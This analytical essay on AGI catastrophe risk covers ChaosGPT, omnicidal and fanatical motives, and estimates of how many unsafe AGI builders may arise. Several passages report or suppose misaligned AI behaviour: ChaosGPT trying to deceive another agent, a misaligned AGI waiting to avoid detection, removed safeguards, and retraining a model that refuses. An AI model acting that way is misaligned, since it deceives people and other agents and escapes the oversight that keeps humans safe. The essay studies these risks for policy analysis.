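In April 2023, about a week after Auto-GPT came out, an anonymous user set up a version called ChaosGPT and gave it five goals, including destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT* reports that the user switched on "continuous mode", which lets the program act without asking permission at each step, despite a warning that it might do things the user would not normally authorise. A video of the results went up on YouTube.

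ChaosGPT planned to search Google for the most destructive weapons, write an article about them, and work out how to include them in its long-term planning. It also tried to get help from a second AI agent. According to Futurism, the second agent replied that it stood for peace, and ChaosGPT then tried to deceive it. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* found that ChaosGPT's only real-world effect was two tweets from an account with 19 followers. One of them called humans "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence".

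ChaosGPT probably failed because its model was too weak. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, it ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and even agents using the stronger GPT-4 usually lost track of long tasks. The program could search, write files and post messages, but it had no laboratory, money or helpers. OpenAI could also have cut off the user's access at any time.

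It is doubtful that ChaosGPT's user wanted to kill everyone, although the episode is often presented as an example of intent without ability. Someone who seriously planned to do so would probably not post a video of the attempt. The user may have been joking, or may have wanted to warn people. The episode still shows that somebody will type such an instruction almost as soon as a program will accept it, and even a joke could be dangerous if the program were able to carry it out. The same user could now run a much stronger model in the same loop, and could choose an open-weight one that somebody had already trained not to refuse.

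### Four aims

It is unclear whether Asahara or ChaosGPT's owner wanted everyone dead. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) separates four aims that people tend to lump together, and treats them as largely independent of motive. The table lists the aims, examples of each (mostly from Kallenborn and Ackerman), and whether a misaligned AGI that killed everyone would give each person or group what they wanted.

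| Aim | Example | Would such an AGI serve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kill a large part of humanity | RISE, an American group that planned to repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened survivors | No, because the survivors would die too |
| Destroy civilisation | Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who wanted people to live without modern technology | No, because nobody would be left to live that way |
| Start an apocalyptic war | Aum Shinrikyo | No, because Asahara expected to come out of it as a saviour |
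| Cause human extinction | The Gaia Liberation Front, whose manifesto calls humanity an alien species | Only if the AGI spared the rest of nature |

Three of the four examples involve environmentalism or hostility to industry, but their aims are very different. Even the Gaia Liberation Front might reject a misaligned AGI, because one that covered the planet with factories would kill the animals too.

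*Who would destroy the world?* (Torres 2016) lists the main motives. Apocalyptic believers think the world must be destroyed to be saved, and some future ecoterrorists may think that only human extinction can save the biosphere. Negative utilitarians think morality is about reducing suffering. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that this view seems to recommend painlessly killing everybody, since the dead don't suffer. Smart meant this as an objection, and Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted it as a platform. A careful negative utilitarian would also want a method that was certain to work, and a misaligned AGI might leave many people alive in misery or create new minds that could suffer.

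The last group has personal reasons, such as a grudge. Torres considers it especially worrying because it may have the most potential members, and argues that the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 would plausibly have pressed a doomsday button if they'd had one. That is possible, but the evidence is thin. People who hate their schoolmates don't necessarily hate everyone else, and someone who wants to be famous needs other people to stay alive.

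### The apocalyptic residual

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He argues that people differ so much that, for almost any action, however foolish or immoral, a small fraction will choose it. Their reasons may include ideological hatred, revenge, delusion, extortion, or curiosity about what would happen. If only a few people can cause mass destruction, probably none of them will want to, but somebody will once everyone has the means.

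Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would destroy a city if doing so were easy. This is a guess, and the number who would want to kill everyone must be smaller.

The guess is still useful for showing how much depends on the number of people with access. If 5,000 people could train an AGI from scratch, and they were as likely as anyone else to belong to the residual, there would be about a 0.5% chance that at least one of them did. If a company published an AGI that 10 million people could run and alter, about ten of those people would belong to the residual.

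One might hope to solve the problem by reducing the number of such people, but Bostrom shows why this would help less than it seems. Nobody knows how many willing people a given technology would need before it devastated civilisation. It might be one, or a thousand. Bostrom treats each power of ten as about equally likely, so if the plausible range covers k powers of ten, halving the residual lowers the chance of devastation by

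log₁₀(2)/k ≈ 0.3/k.

That is 10 percentage points if the range runs from one person to a thousand, and 5 points if it runs from one to a million. Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would reduce the risk by 5% or 10%. If a single person were enough, even a very successful programme would have to reach everybody.

Bostrom therefore considers much more intrusive policing. In one example, every person wears a collar of cameras and microphones, and software alerts the police to suspicious behaviour. This would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's income. He sets the drawbacks aside, but Ćirković raises an important one in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. Living under a repressive government may make some people want to destroy the world, so a system for catching the residual could also add people to it.

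Ćirković's main example comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a scientist sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence about how many people would react like this, and Asahara gathered his followers in a peaceful democracy. Still, Bostrom's calculation assumes that the number of people who want to kill everyone stays the same when policing changes.

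### Fanatics who want to live

People who want to kill everyone may matter less than those who want to rule, punish or purify the world. Althaus and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, define fanaticism as the combination of complete certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. They judge it a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, including the mass killings under Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They counted only intentional killing, so the list leaves out accidental famines. They also acknowledge that they are not historians and that some of their classifications are debatable.

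Fanatics have practical advantages over people who want everyone dead. Fanatics can promise their followers a better world, so they can build parties and armies and sometimes take over a state. They also want to survive, so they have reason to plan patiently and keep their AI under control. Althaus and colleagues write that "an AI aligned with Stalin probably won't usher in utopia", and research that makes AI more obedient would help fanatics control theirs too.

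Some fanatics might want something worse than extinction. In a survey of 1,084 people in six countries, Althaus and colleagues asked whether humans should create a hell, if one doesn't already exist, where the wicked would suffer terribly forever. Between 11% and 25%, depending on the country, agreed and gave consistent answers to two related questions. Agreeing in a survey is very different from building a hell, but a ruler who held this opinion and had a superintelligent AI might be able to build one.

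The essay's estimate that 500 million to a billion people are fanatics is much less convincing. It relies partly on a poll in which about 20% of American adults agreed that God has called Christians to exercise dominion over society. That question doesn't mention violence, which the essay describes as its best measure of fanaticism. The countries whose governments the essay describes as clearly fanatical (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan) have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its income.

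Fanaticism also makes it harder to build things. Nazi Germany's hostility to "Jewish physics" hindered its nuclear programme, and Aum promoted people for devotion rather than competence. But the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb by leaving its physicists fairly free to do physics. A regime could give its AI engineers the same freedom, and let them test its AGI properly, as long as they stayed out of politics.

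### Why nobody has a good count

David Althaus has said he knows of no quantitative estimate of how many people want to kill everyone. An ordinary survey probably couldn't produce a reliable one. If the true rate were one in a million, a survey of 1,400 people would almost certainly include none. But if one respondent in a hundred said yes carelessly or as a joke, 14 people would appear to want everyone dead.

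Polls on whether people would press a button to end humanity share this problem. They are also about an imaginary button, which takes no effort to press and hurts nobody. Some people may say yes because they are unhappy that day, or because they picture everyone vanishing painlessly. An AGI project would take months or years, and the builder could change his mind at any point.

Belief in the apocalypse is easier to measure than the desire to cause it, but it doesn't imply that desire. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study of 1,409 American adults by the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues, in which nearly one in three expected the world to end in their lifetime. The researchers recruited people from a range of religions, so the figure may not hold for the whole country. People who thought the end was near were more willing to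 support drastic action against global threats such as nuclear war, which would be surprising if they wanted the world to end.

The study also measured whether people thought the end would be good or bad. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims tended to see it more positively than others, as a step towards something better. They also tended to think that God would cause it, so most would have no reason to do it themselves. Kallenborn and Ackerman similarly distinguish believers who prepare for the end from the much smaller number who think they must cause it.

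The best evidence that some people want some kind of global catastrophe is the list of known cases, which includes Aum, RISE and a few others. Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people want to exterminate humanity. But lists of known cases leave out anyone who kept quiet, and they include people who only wrote about causing a catastrophe.

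### Obedient or misaligned

An AGI that killed everyone on its builder's orders would be aligned with its builder. A builder who wanted to kill everyone would usually prefer an AGI like this to a misaligned one, because it could plan an attack as instructed and try again if the first attempt failed. A misaligned AGI might pursue a goal unrelated to killing people, or behave so badly early on that somebody noticed and switched it off.

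Someone who wanted to kill everyone but couldn't make an AGI obey him might deliberately build a misaligned one. He would have to agree with Yudkowsky that a sufficiently powerful AI will kill everyone unless somebody solves a very hard technical problem, which he could leave unsolved. An omnicidal person who agreed with LeCun, who rejects that view, would see no point in trying. A misaligned AGI could also keep going after the police arrested its builder, whereas an obedient one might stop when it no longer received orders. The builder would not worry about losing control of the AGI if he expected to die anyway.

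Someone who wants to kill everyone might not need to build an AGI. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe "existential spoilers", terrorists who sabotage a measure that protects humanity, for example by removing the safeguards from a superintelligent AI. They think many terrorist groups, or even one person, might have the technical skill for this kind of sabotage. An employee of an AI company would be well placed to do it.

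Terrorists could even cause a disaster of this kind without wanting one. After a major attack, a government might hurriedly deploy a superintelligent AI to hunt down those responsible, and remove its safeguards so it could work faster.

### The case for doubting all this

Despite these scenarios, Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorism is extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near to medium term. Terrorists who wanted to do so have always fallen far short of the necessary ability. After the subway attack, prominent officials and scholars predicted that terrorists would use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons to kill huge numbers of people within five or ten years. That did not happen, and the deadliest terrorist attack of that decade, on 11 September 2001, used hijacked airliners.

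Groups also have trouble agreeing on something so extreme. One person may want everyone dead for reasons that make sense to nobody else, but a group needs a shared ideology, and few ideologies involve killing their own believers. For example, two college students founded RISE in Chicago around 1971, and their plot collapsed when some of their recruits went to the police.

The argument about ability is weaker for AGI than for older weapons. Kallenborn and Ackerman themselves say that once somebody has invented superintelligence, the risk that terrorists will use it will rise immediately and keep rising as the knowledge spreads. They also expect safety standards to do little against terrorists, who can ignore them. How hard superintelligence would be for terrorists to build depends on whether they need a large data centre or just a laptop and an internet connection.

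The argument about groups would also be much weaker if one person could use an AGI in place of fellow conspirators. RISE's founders had to rely on recruits who had consciences. One person with a downloaded AGI would need far fewer human helpers, and could retrain the model if it refused.

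## How many unsafe builders there would be

The 72 AGI projects that Rendall and colleagues mention come from *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), the closest thing there is to a census of would-be builders. For the survey, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that Seth Baum directs, tried to find every project working towards AGI.

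### What the 2020 survey counted

Private companies ran 39 of the 72 projects, at least in part, and universities ran 15. The projects were mainly based in 23 countries and had partners in 14 more. Nearly half were American, and five were Chinese. Fifty-three had roughly 15 full-time staff or fewer. The four largest were OpenAI, DeepMind and two attempts to simulate the brain, both in Lausanne.

Nine projects had known military links, mostly research grants from bodies such as DARPA, the US military's research agency. The survey found no armed force pursuing AGI for a major strategic purpose, but it used only public sources, so it would have missed a secret programme.

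Fitzgerald and colleagues could identify a position on safety for only 34 of the 72 projects they surveyed. Of these, 18 were doing safety work, 12 acknowledged the problem without working on it, and 4 dismissed it. The other 38 may have cared about safety without saying so, but the researchers interpret the overall results as a sign of widespread neglect.

The total depended heavily on where Fitzgerald and colleagues looked. A 2017 survey had found 45 projects. The new one added 39, and 26 of those came from sources the first survey had not used, mainly GitHub and the business directory Crunchbase. They also searched mostly in English, so they call their total of 72 a lower bound.

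### Developers with the means

Many of those projects could never have paid for a frontier model. A count of capable builders has to start with computing power. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4 took about twice that many, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the cost of GPT-4's training run at $41 million.

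Twelve developers made the 33 models: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Inflection, the Saudi oil company Aramco, and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai. Only OpenAI, Google's DeepMind and Meta (then Facebook) were in the 2020 survey. Four of the other nine did not exist yet. So a list of those who said they were building AGI was a poor guide to who would have the means to build it five years later.

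Epoch AI's list has gaps too. It leaves out DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, whose models had used less computing. Adding them brings the total to 15 developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives DeepSeek as an example of a small company that rules based on a developer's size could miss. Epoch AI also could not rule out that another 22 models belonged on the list. When companies publish too little, it often estimates a model's computing from test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

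The number falls quickly as the threshold rises. At 10²⁶ operations, Epoch AI's table has estimates for only two models, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and labels the second speculative. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI company (formerly xAI) as the five largest frontier developers.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts that 235 notable models will have passed 10²⁶ operations by 2030 in its middle scenario, with 61 in the low scenario and 528 in the high one. The twelve developers above averaged nearly three models each, and at that rate 235 models would come from about 85 developers.

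But by 2030 a model of that size would be far behind the leaders. The same scenario projects only 11 models that year within a factor of ten of the largest training run (range 3 to 56). If the forecast is right, the number of models near the frontier will stay fairly small while the number behind it grows.

### How the pool grows as the price falls

No one has counted the people and organisations that could build an AGI at a given price. The numbers in this table are guesses, and each could easily be several times too high or too low.

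| Cost of training an AGI | Who could pay and find the staff | Guess at their number |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | The largest developers, a dozen or so other technology companies, a few governments | 20 |
| $10 million | Medium-sized companies, most governments, big universities, very rich people | 1,000 |
| $10,000 | Skilled programmers with some savings | 100,000 |

The first guess is the safest, because few organisations operate on that scale. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) forecasts that single training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. It estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and such a cluster needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power.

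If AGI cost $10 million, middle-income countries could build it. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) examines whether Brazil and Mexico could train a model on the scale of DeepSeek's V3. The aim is a model good enough for schools, legal work and government offices, but short of the frontier. If an AGI cost no more than that, a ministry that only wanted help with office work might build one. By May 2025, there were already at least 324 models trained with more than 10²³ operations. At GPT-4's cost per operation, a model at that threshold would have cost only about $200,000 to train, though the largest of the 324 cost far more.

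The guess for AGI that costs $10,000 to build is the weakest. Tens of thousands of people copied Auto-GPT, which suggests that many programmers would be interested. But many of those people could not train a model, and the count leaves out plenty of capable people who never used Auto-GPT.

All three guesses are about training from scratch. If a developer published an AGI's weights, the pool would jump straight past the bottom row.

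### At least one

Suppose N actors are able to build AGI, and each has a probability p of building it unsafely. If their choices and mistakes are independent, the chance that none of them does so is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one unsafe builder is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Chance for each actor (p) | 3 actors | 30 actors | 300 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
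| 1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 5% | 14% | 79% | Nearly 100% |

When p is small, the answer depends almost entirely on N times p. If every builder were ten times safer but there were ten times as many builders, the answer would be almost the same.

We can also use the formula to work out how careful everyone would have to be. With 20 able actors, an unsafe builder becomes more likely than not once p passes 1 in 29. With 1,000 actors the threshold is about 1 in 1,400, and with 100,000 it is about 1 in 144,000, a lower failure rate than any profession achieves.

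Nobody has measured p. Four of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey (5.6%) openly dismissed safety concerns, but that is a count of opinions, and most of those projects were never going to build an AGI. The formula gives the chance of an unsafe builder, not of a catastrophe, because a single failure might not cause one.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The worst of the assumptions is that builders are independent, because builders who share methods and models tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is easy and nobody builds unsafely, and a 50% chance that it is hard and p is 10%. The average p is still 5%. With three builders, the chance of at least one unsafe one is still about 14%, but with 30 it is 48%, instead of the 79% it would be if they were independent. With 300 it is about 50%, and more builders can't raise it further because nobody builds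 unsafely if alignment is easy.

In the extreme case, everybody runs copies of one model, and the number of owners hardly matters. In the comments on Bergal's essay, one commenter argued that copies of an AGI would probably cooperate so well that they would act as one agent, even if nobody told them about each other. Another replied that two copies can have opposed aims, as when developers train a system to compete with itself, and that each customer would adapt their copy to a different task. Both could be partly right, since a flaw in the original would appear in nearly every copy, and each owner could then add others.

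The formula also gives every builder the same p, and the cases of xAI, Moonshot and a hobbyist with OpenClaw suggest that this is badly wrong. If 25 of the 30 builders each have a 1% chance of building unsafely and the other five each have a 25% chance, the average is still 5%, and the chance of at least one unsafe builder rises slightly, to 82%. Without those five, it drops to 22%. So finding the few worst builders may be more useful than making every builder slightly safer. But the worst ones may be hard to identify beforehand, and new candidates keep appearing as AGI gets cheaper.

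p is not fixed either. If somebody published a cheap method that made AGI much safer, most builders would use it, even sceptics, because it would cost little and improve the product. If it cut each builder's chance of being unsafe from 5% to 0.5%, the chance of at least one unsafe builder among 30 would fall from 79% to 14%. The method would not help with people who want to do harm. Nobody knows how many of them there are, but they are so rare that they barely matter among 30 builders. Among millions of people with access to an AGI, they could be most of the remaining danger.

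Finally, many organisations and people who could build an AGI never try. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues found many organisations that said they were focused on AGI but showed no other sign of working on it, and left them out of the count of 72. Of the 70 projects active in 2017, 13 had stopped three years later. Aramco has trained a very large model, but an oil company has little reason to build an AGI when it can rent one. Low prices for using AGI may even put people off building it, since few would spend $10,000 on training one if they could use a better one for $20 a month.

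The probability p is the chance that an actor tries to build AGI multiplied by the chance that, if it tries, it builds unsafely. If 1,000 actors are able to build it, 3% try and one in twenty of those builds unsafely, the chance of at least one unsafe builder is 78%, about the same as if 30 actors were certain to try. Most of the uncertainty is in the share who try, and the best precedent is encouraging, since dozens of countries could probably have built nuclear weapons and only nine have them today.

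### The most optimistic builder decides

Good intentions don't solve the problem either. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, each of whom can take a step that affects all the others. If each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is good for the group, because it takes only one person to act, and that person will usually be the one who most overestimates the benefits.

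Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the "winner's curse" at auctions. The winner has offered more than anyone else thought the item was worth, which suggests that he has paid too much.

The curse grows with the number of developers. Suppose that releasing a certain AGI would do harm, with a true value of −2. None of the developers is greedy or careless, but each one's estimate of that value has an independent random error, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer would wrongly conclude that release was a good idea only 2.3% of the time. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is 11% with five developers, 37% with 20, and 90% with 100.

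This is the same formula as before, with honest error as the source of p. It has the same weakness, because developers who rely on the same research will make many of the same mistakes. But it also shows how a field of conscientious people could still produce a reckless decision. LeCun, for example, is sincere about open models, but releasing them would still be dangerous if he is wrong about the danger they pose.

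Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" to discourage people from acting alone, and consider three ways of following it. The members of the group can share their evidence and reasoning until they agree. If they can't talk, each can allow for the curse by acting only when the case looks much better than break-even. Or they can defer to the group's judgement, even when they think it is mistaken. A developer who learned that 19 equally well-informed rivals had decided against a release would have good reason to doubt his own estimate.

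One objection to conformity is that it would also have stopped many useful people who acted alone, such as whistleblowers and scientists who published results their colleagues considered dangerous nonsense. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. The objection is fair when conformity is proposed as a general rule, but it is weaker for an act that nobody could undo, because the useful people who acted alone in the past mostly worked on things that others could correct if they were wrong.

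The principle is also hard to apply in practice, because it requires people to know who the others are and care what they think. A handful of large companies might meet those conditions, but a hundred thousand hobbyists would not, and neither would a company whose profits depend on the optimistic answer.

### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and then led the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario, doubted that a world of many builders would ever arrive. He made the argument in a comment on Bergal's essay:

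1. Before many people can build AGI, there will be a time when only a few can.
2. One of those few will probably build it.
3. Once one AGI exists, things will quickly get either much worse or much better.

If he is right, calculations with 300 or 100,000 builders describe a situation that will never arise, because the first AGI will already have caused the catastrophe or its owners will have used it to make the world safe from later ones.

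Kokotajlo still thought the scenario worth considering because he saw two ways it could happen. One is a "hardware overhang", in which the world already has a great deal of computing power when somebody finds the missing idea and fails to keep it secret. Many people could then build AGI at almost the same time. The other is a ban on AGI research that works for a while. Chips and methods might keep improving during the ban, so many more people would be able to build AGI when it collapsed than when it began. Similarly, Barnett argues that a treaty limiting training would probably not hold for more than a few months unless governments also restricted research.

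One commenter disputed the second step. If the average able actor had a 1% chance of building an unaligned AGI, because of laws, frightening accidents or ordinary caution, about 100 actors would become able to build one before any of them did. (The chance that at least one would build it passes 50% at 69 actors.) Kokotajlo was pessimistic about frightening accidents as a deterrent, because he expected an AGI capable of serious damage to be clever enough to wait. Another participant had met two people, too small a sample to generalize from, for whom building AGI was an important goal. One thought it morally good for AGI to make the universe more complex, and the other was "prepared to walk over bodies" to build it.

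Events so far support Kokotajlo more than the commenter on this point. Despite alarming accidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, none of the five largest developers has stopped trying to build more capable systems. If 20 actors could build a $1 billion AGI, it is very unlikely that all of them would decline. The first to build it may do so carefully, but then the first AGI would be safe and the argument about later builders would apply.

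The third step is much more doubtful. Another commenter expected progress to be gradual, so that the first AGI would arrive in a world full of systems nearly as good. He imagined one AGI that cost $10 billion to deploy, 100 slightly weaker systems at $100 million each, and a million still weaker ones at $10,000 each. Each group would cost $10 billion in total, so the weaker systems together could outweigh the best one.

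He admitted that this fails if an AGI is expensive to develop but cheap to run, because its owner can then make many copies. Current AI fits this pattern, so the first builder could be in a much stronger position than the commenter's figures imply, at least until someone else trains an equally good model.

A developer strong enough to stop everyone else might still not do it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. It proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union refused and continued its bomb programme. An AI company would face more obstacles than President Truman did, since sabotaging a rival's data centre is a crime, and sabotaging a foreign government's could start a war. The company's managers might also not want to stop others from building AGI.

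The objection does expose a tension in the argument about later builders, which holds only if attack is so easy that a single late AGI could overwhelm a world that already has others. In that case, the first builder should have been able to disable its competitors' projects. If it could not, perhaps a latecomer could not destroy everybody either. This does not defeat the argument, because somebody who wants to stop every AGI project has to find them all and keep watching for new ones, without killing the people nearby, while an AGI that doesn't care who dies needs to succeed only once.

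### The time between the first builder and the rest

The importance of Kokotajlo's objection depends on how long the first builder has before others catch up. For large companies the gap is short. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the average lag of Chinese models behind the American frontier since 2023 at seven months, and the best open-weight models have recently lagged by less. The gap is much longer for people with less money. At the rates Barnett cites, the price of a training run would take about one to four years to fall from $1 billion to $10 million, and much longer to come within a hobbyist's budget.

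The gap may be shorter if AGI depends on a new idea. A commenter on Bergal's essay observed that the cost of a brand-new method can fall a long way within a year because nobody has yet learned to run it efficiently, while the same drop might take a couple of years for a widely used method. Other builders could therefore follow sooner if the first AGI is based on something like LeCun's planning machines than if it is based on a very large language model.

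A seven-month lead leaves little time to change the world much, unless the AGI itself speeds up technological progress. Rendall and colleagues report that over half the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave at least even odds that technology would advance more than ten times as fast within five years of AI overtaking people at most tasks. If progress were ten times as fast from the start, a seven-month lead would be worth almost six years at the old pace, which might be enough for a decisive advantage. But Rendall and colleagues also report that some analysts think spies would make any lead short-lived. AI that speeds up research would make AGI cheaper for followers to build, too.

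If the first AGI does not change things within a few months, the next builders will be other large companies and perhaps a government or two, which might make about 20 in total. With p at 5%, the chance that at least one of the 20 is unsafe is 64%, and with p at 1% it is 18%. These are the formula's most useful figures, because this many builders could exist before anybody has had time to act on the first AGI, and most of them are already known.

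The pools of 1,000 and 100,000 would take years to form, and the leaders would have had AGI throughout that time. The calculations for those pools apply only if, during those years, governments and companies neither lose control of their own systems nor do much about anyone else's. That is quite possible if they are focused on selling subscriptions. But a forecast about hobbyists in that world depends on everything the leaders do first, so it deserves much less confidence.

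If a company or a thief published an AGI's weights early, hobbyists would instead get it within months of the first builder, or on the same day. Each hobbyist could run only a few copies, while the leaders could run thousands, but nobody would have had years to prepare for hobbyists having AGI.
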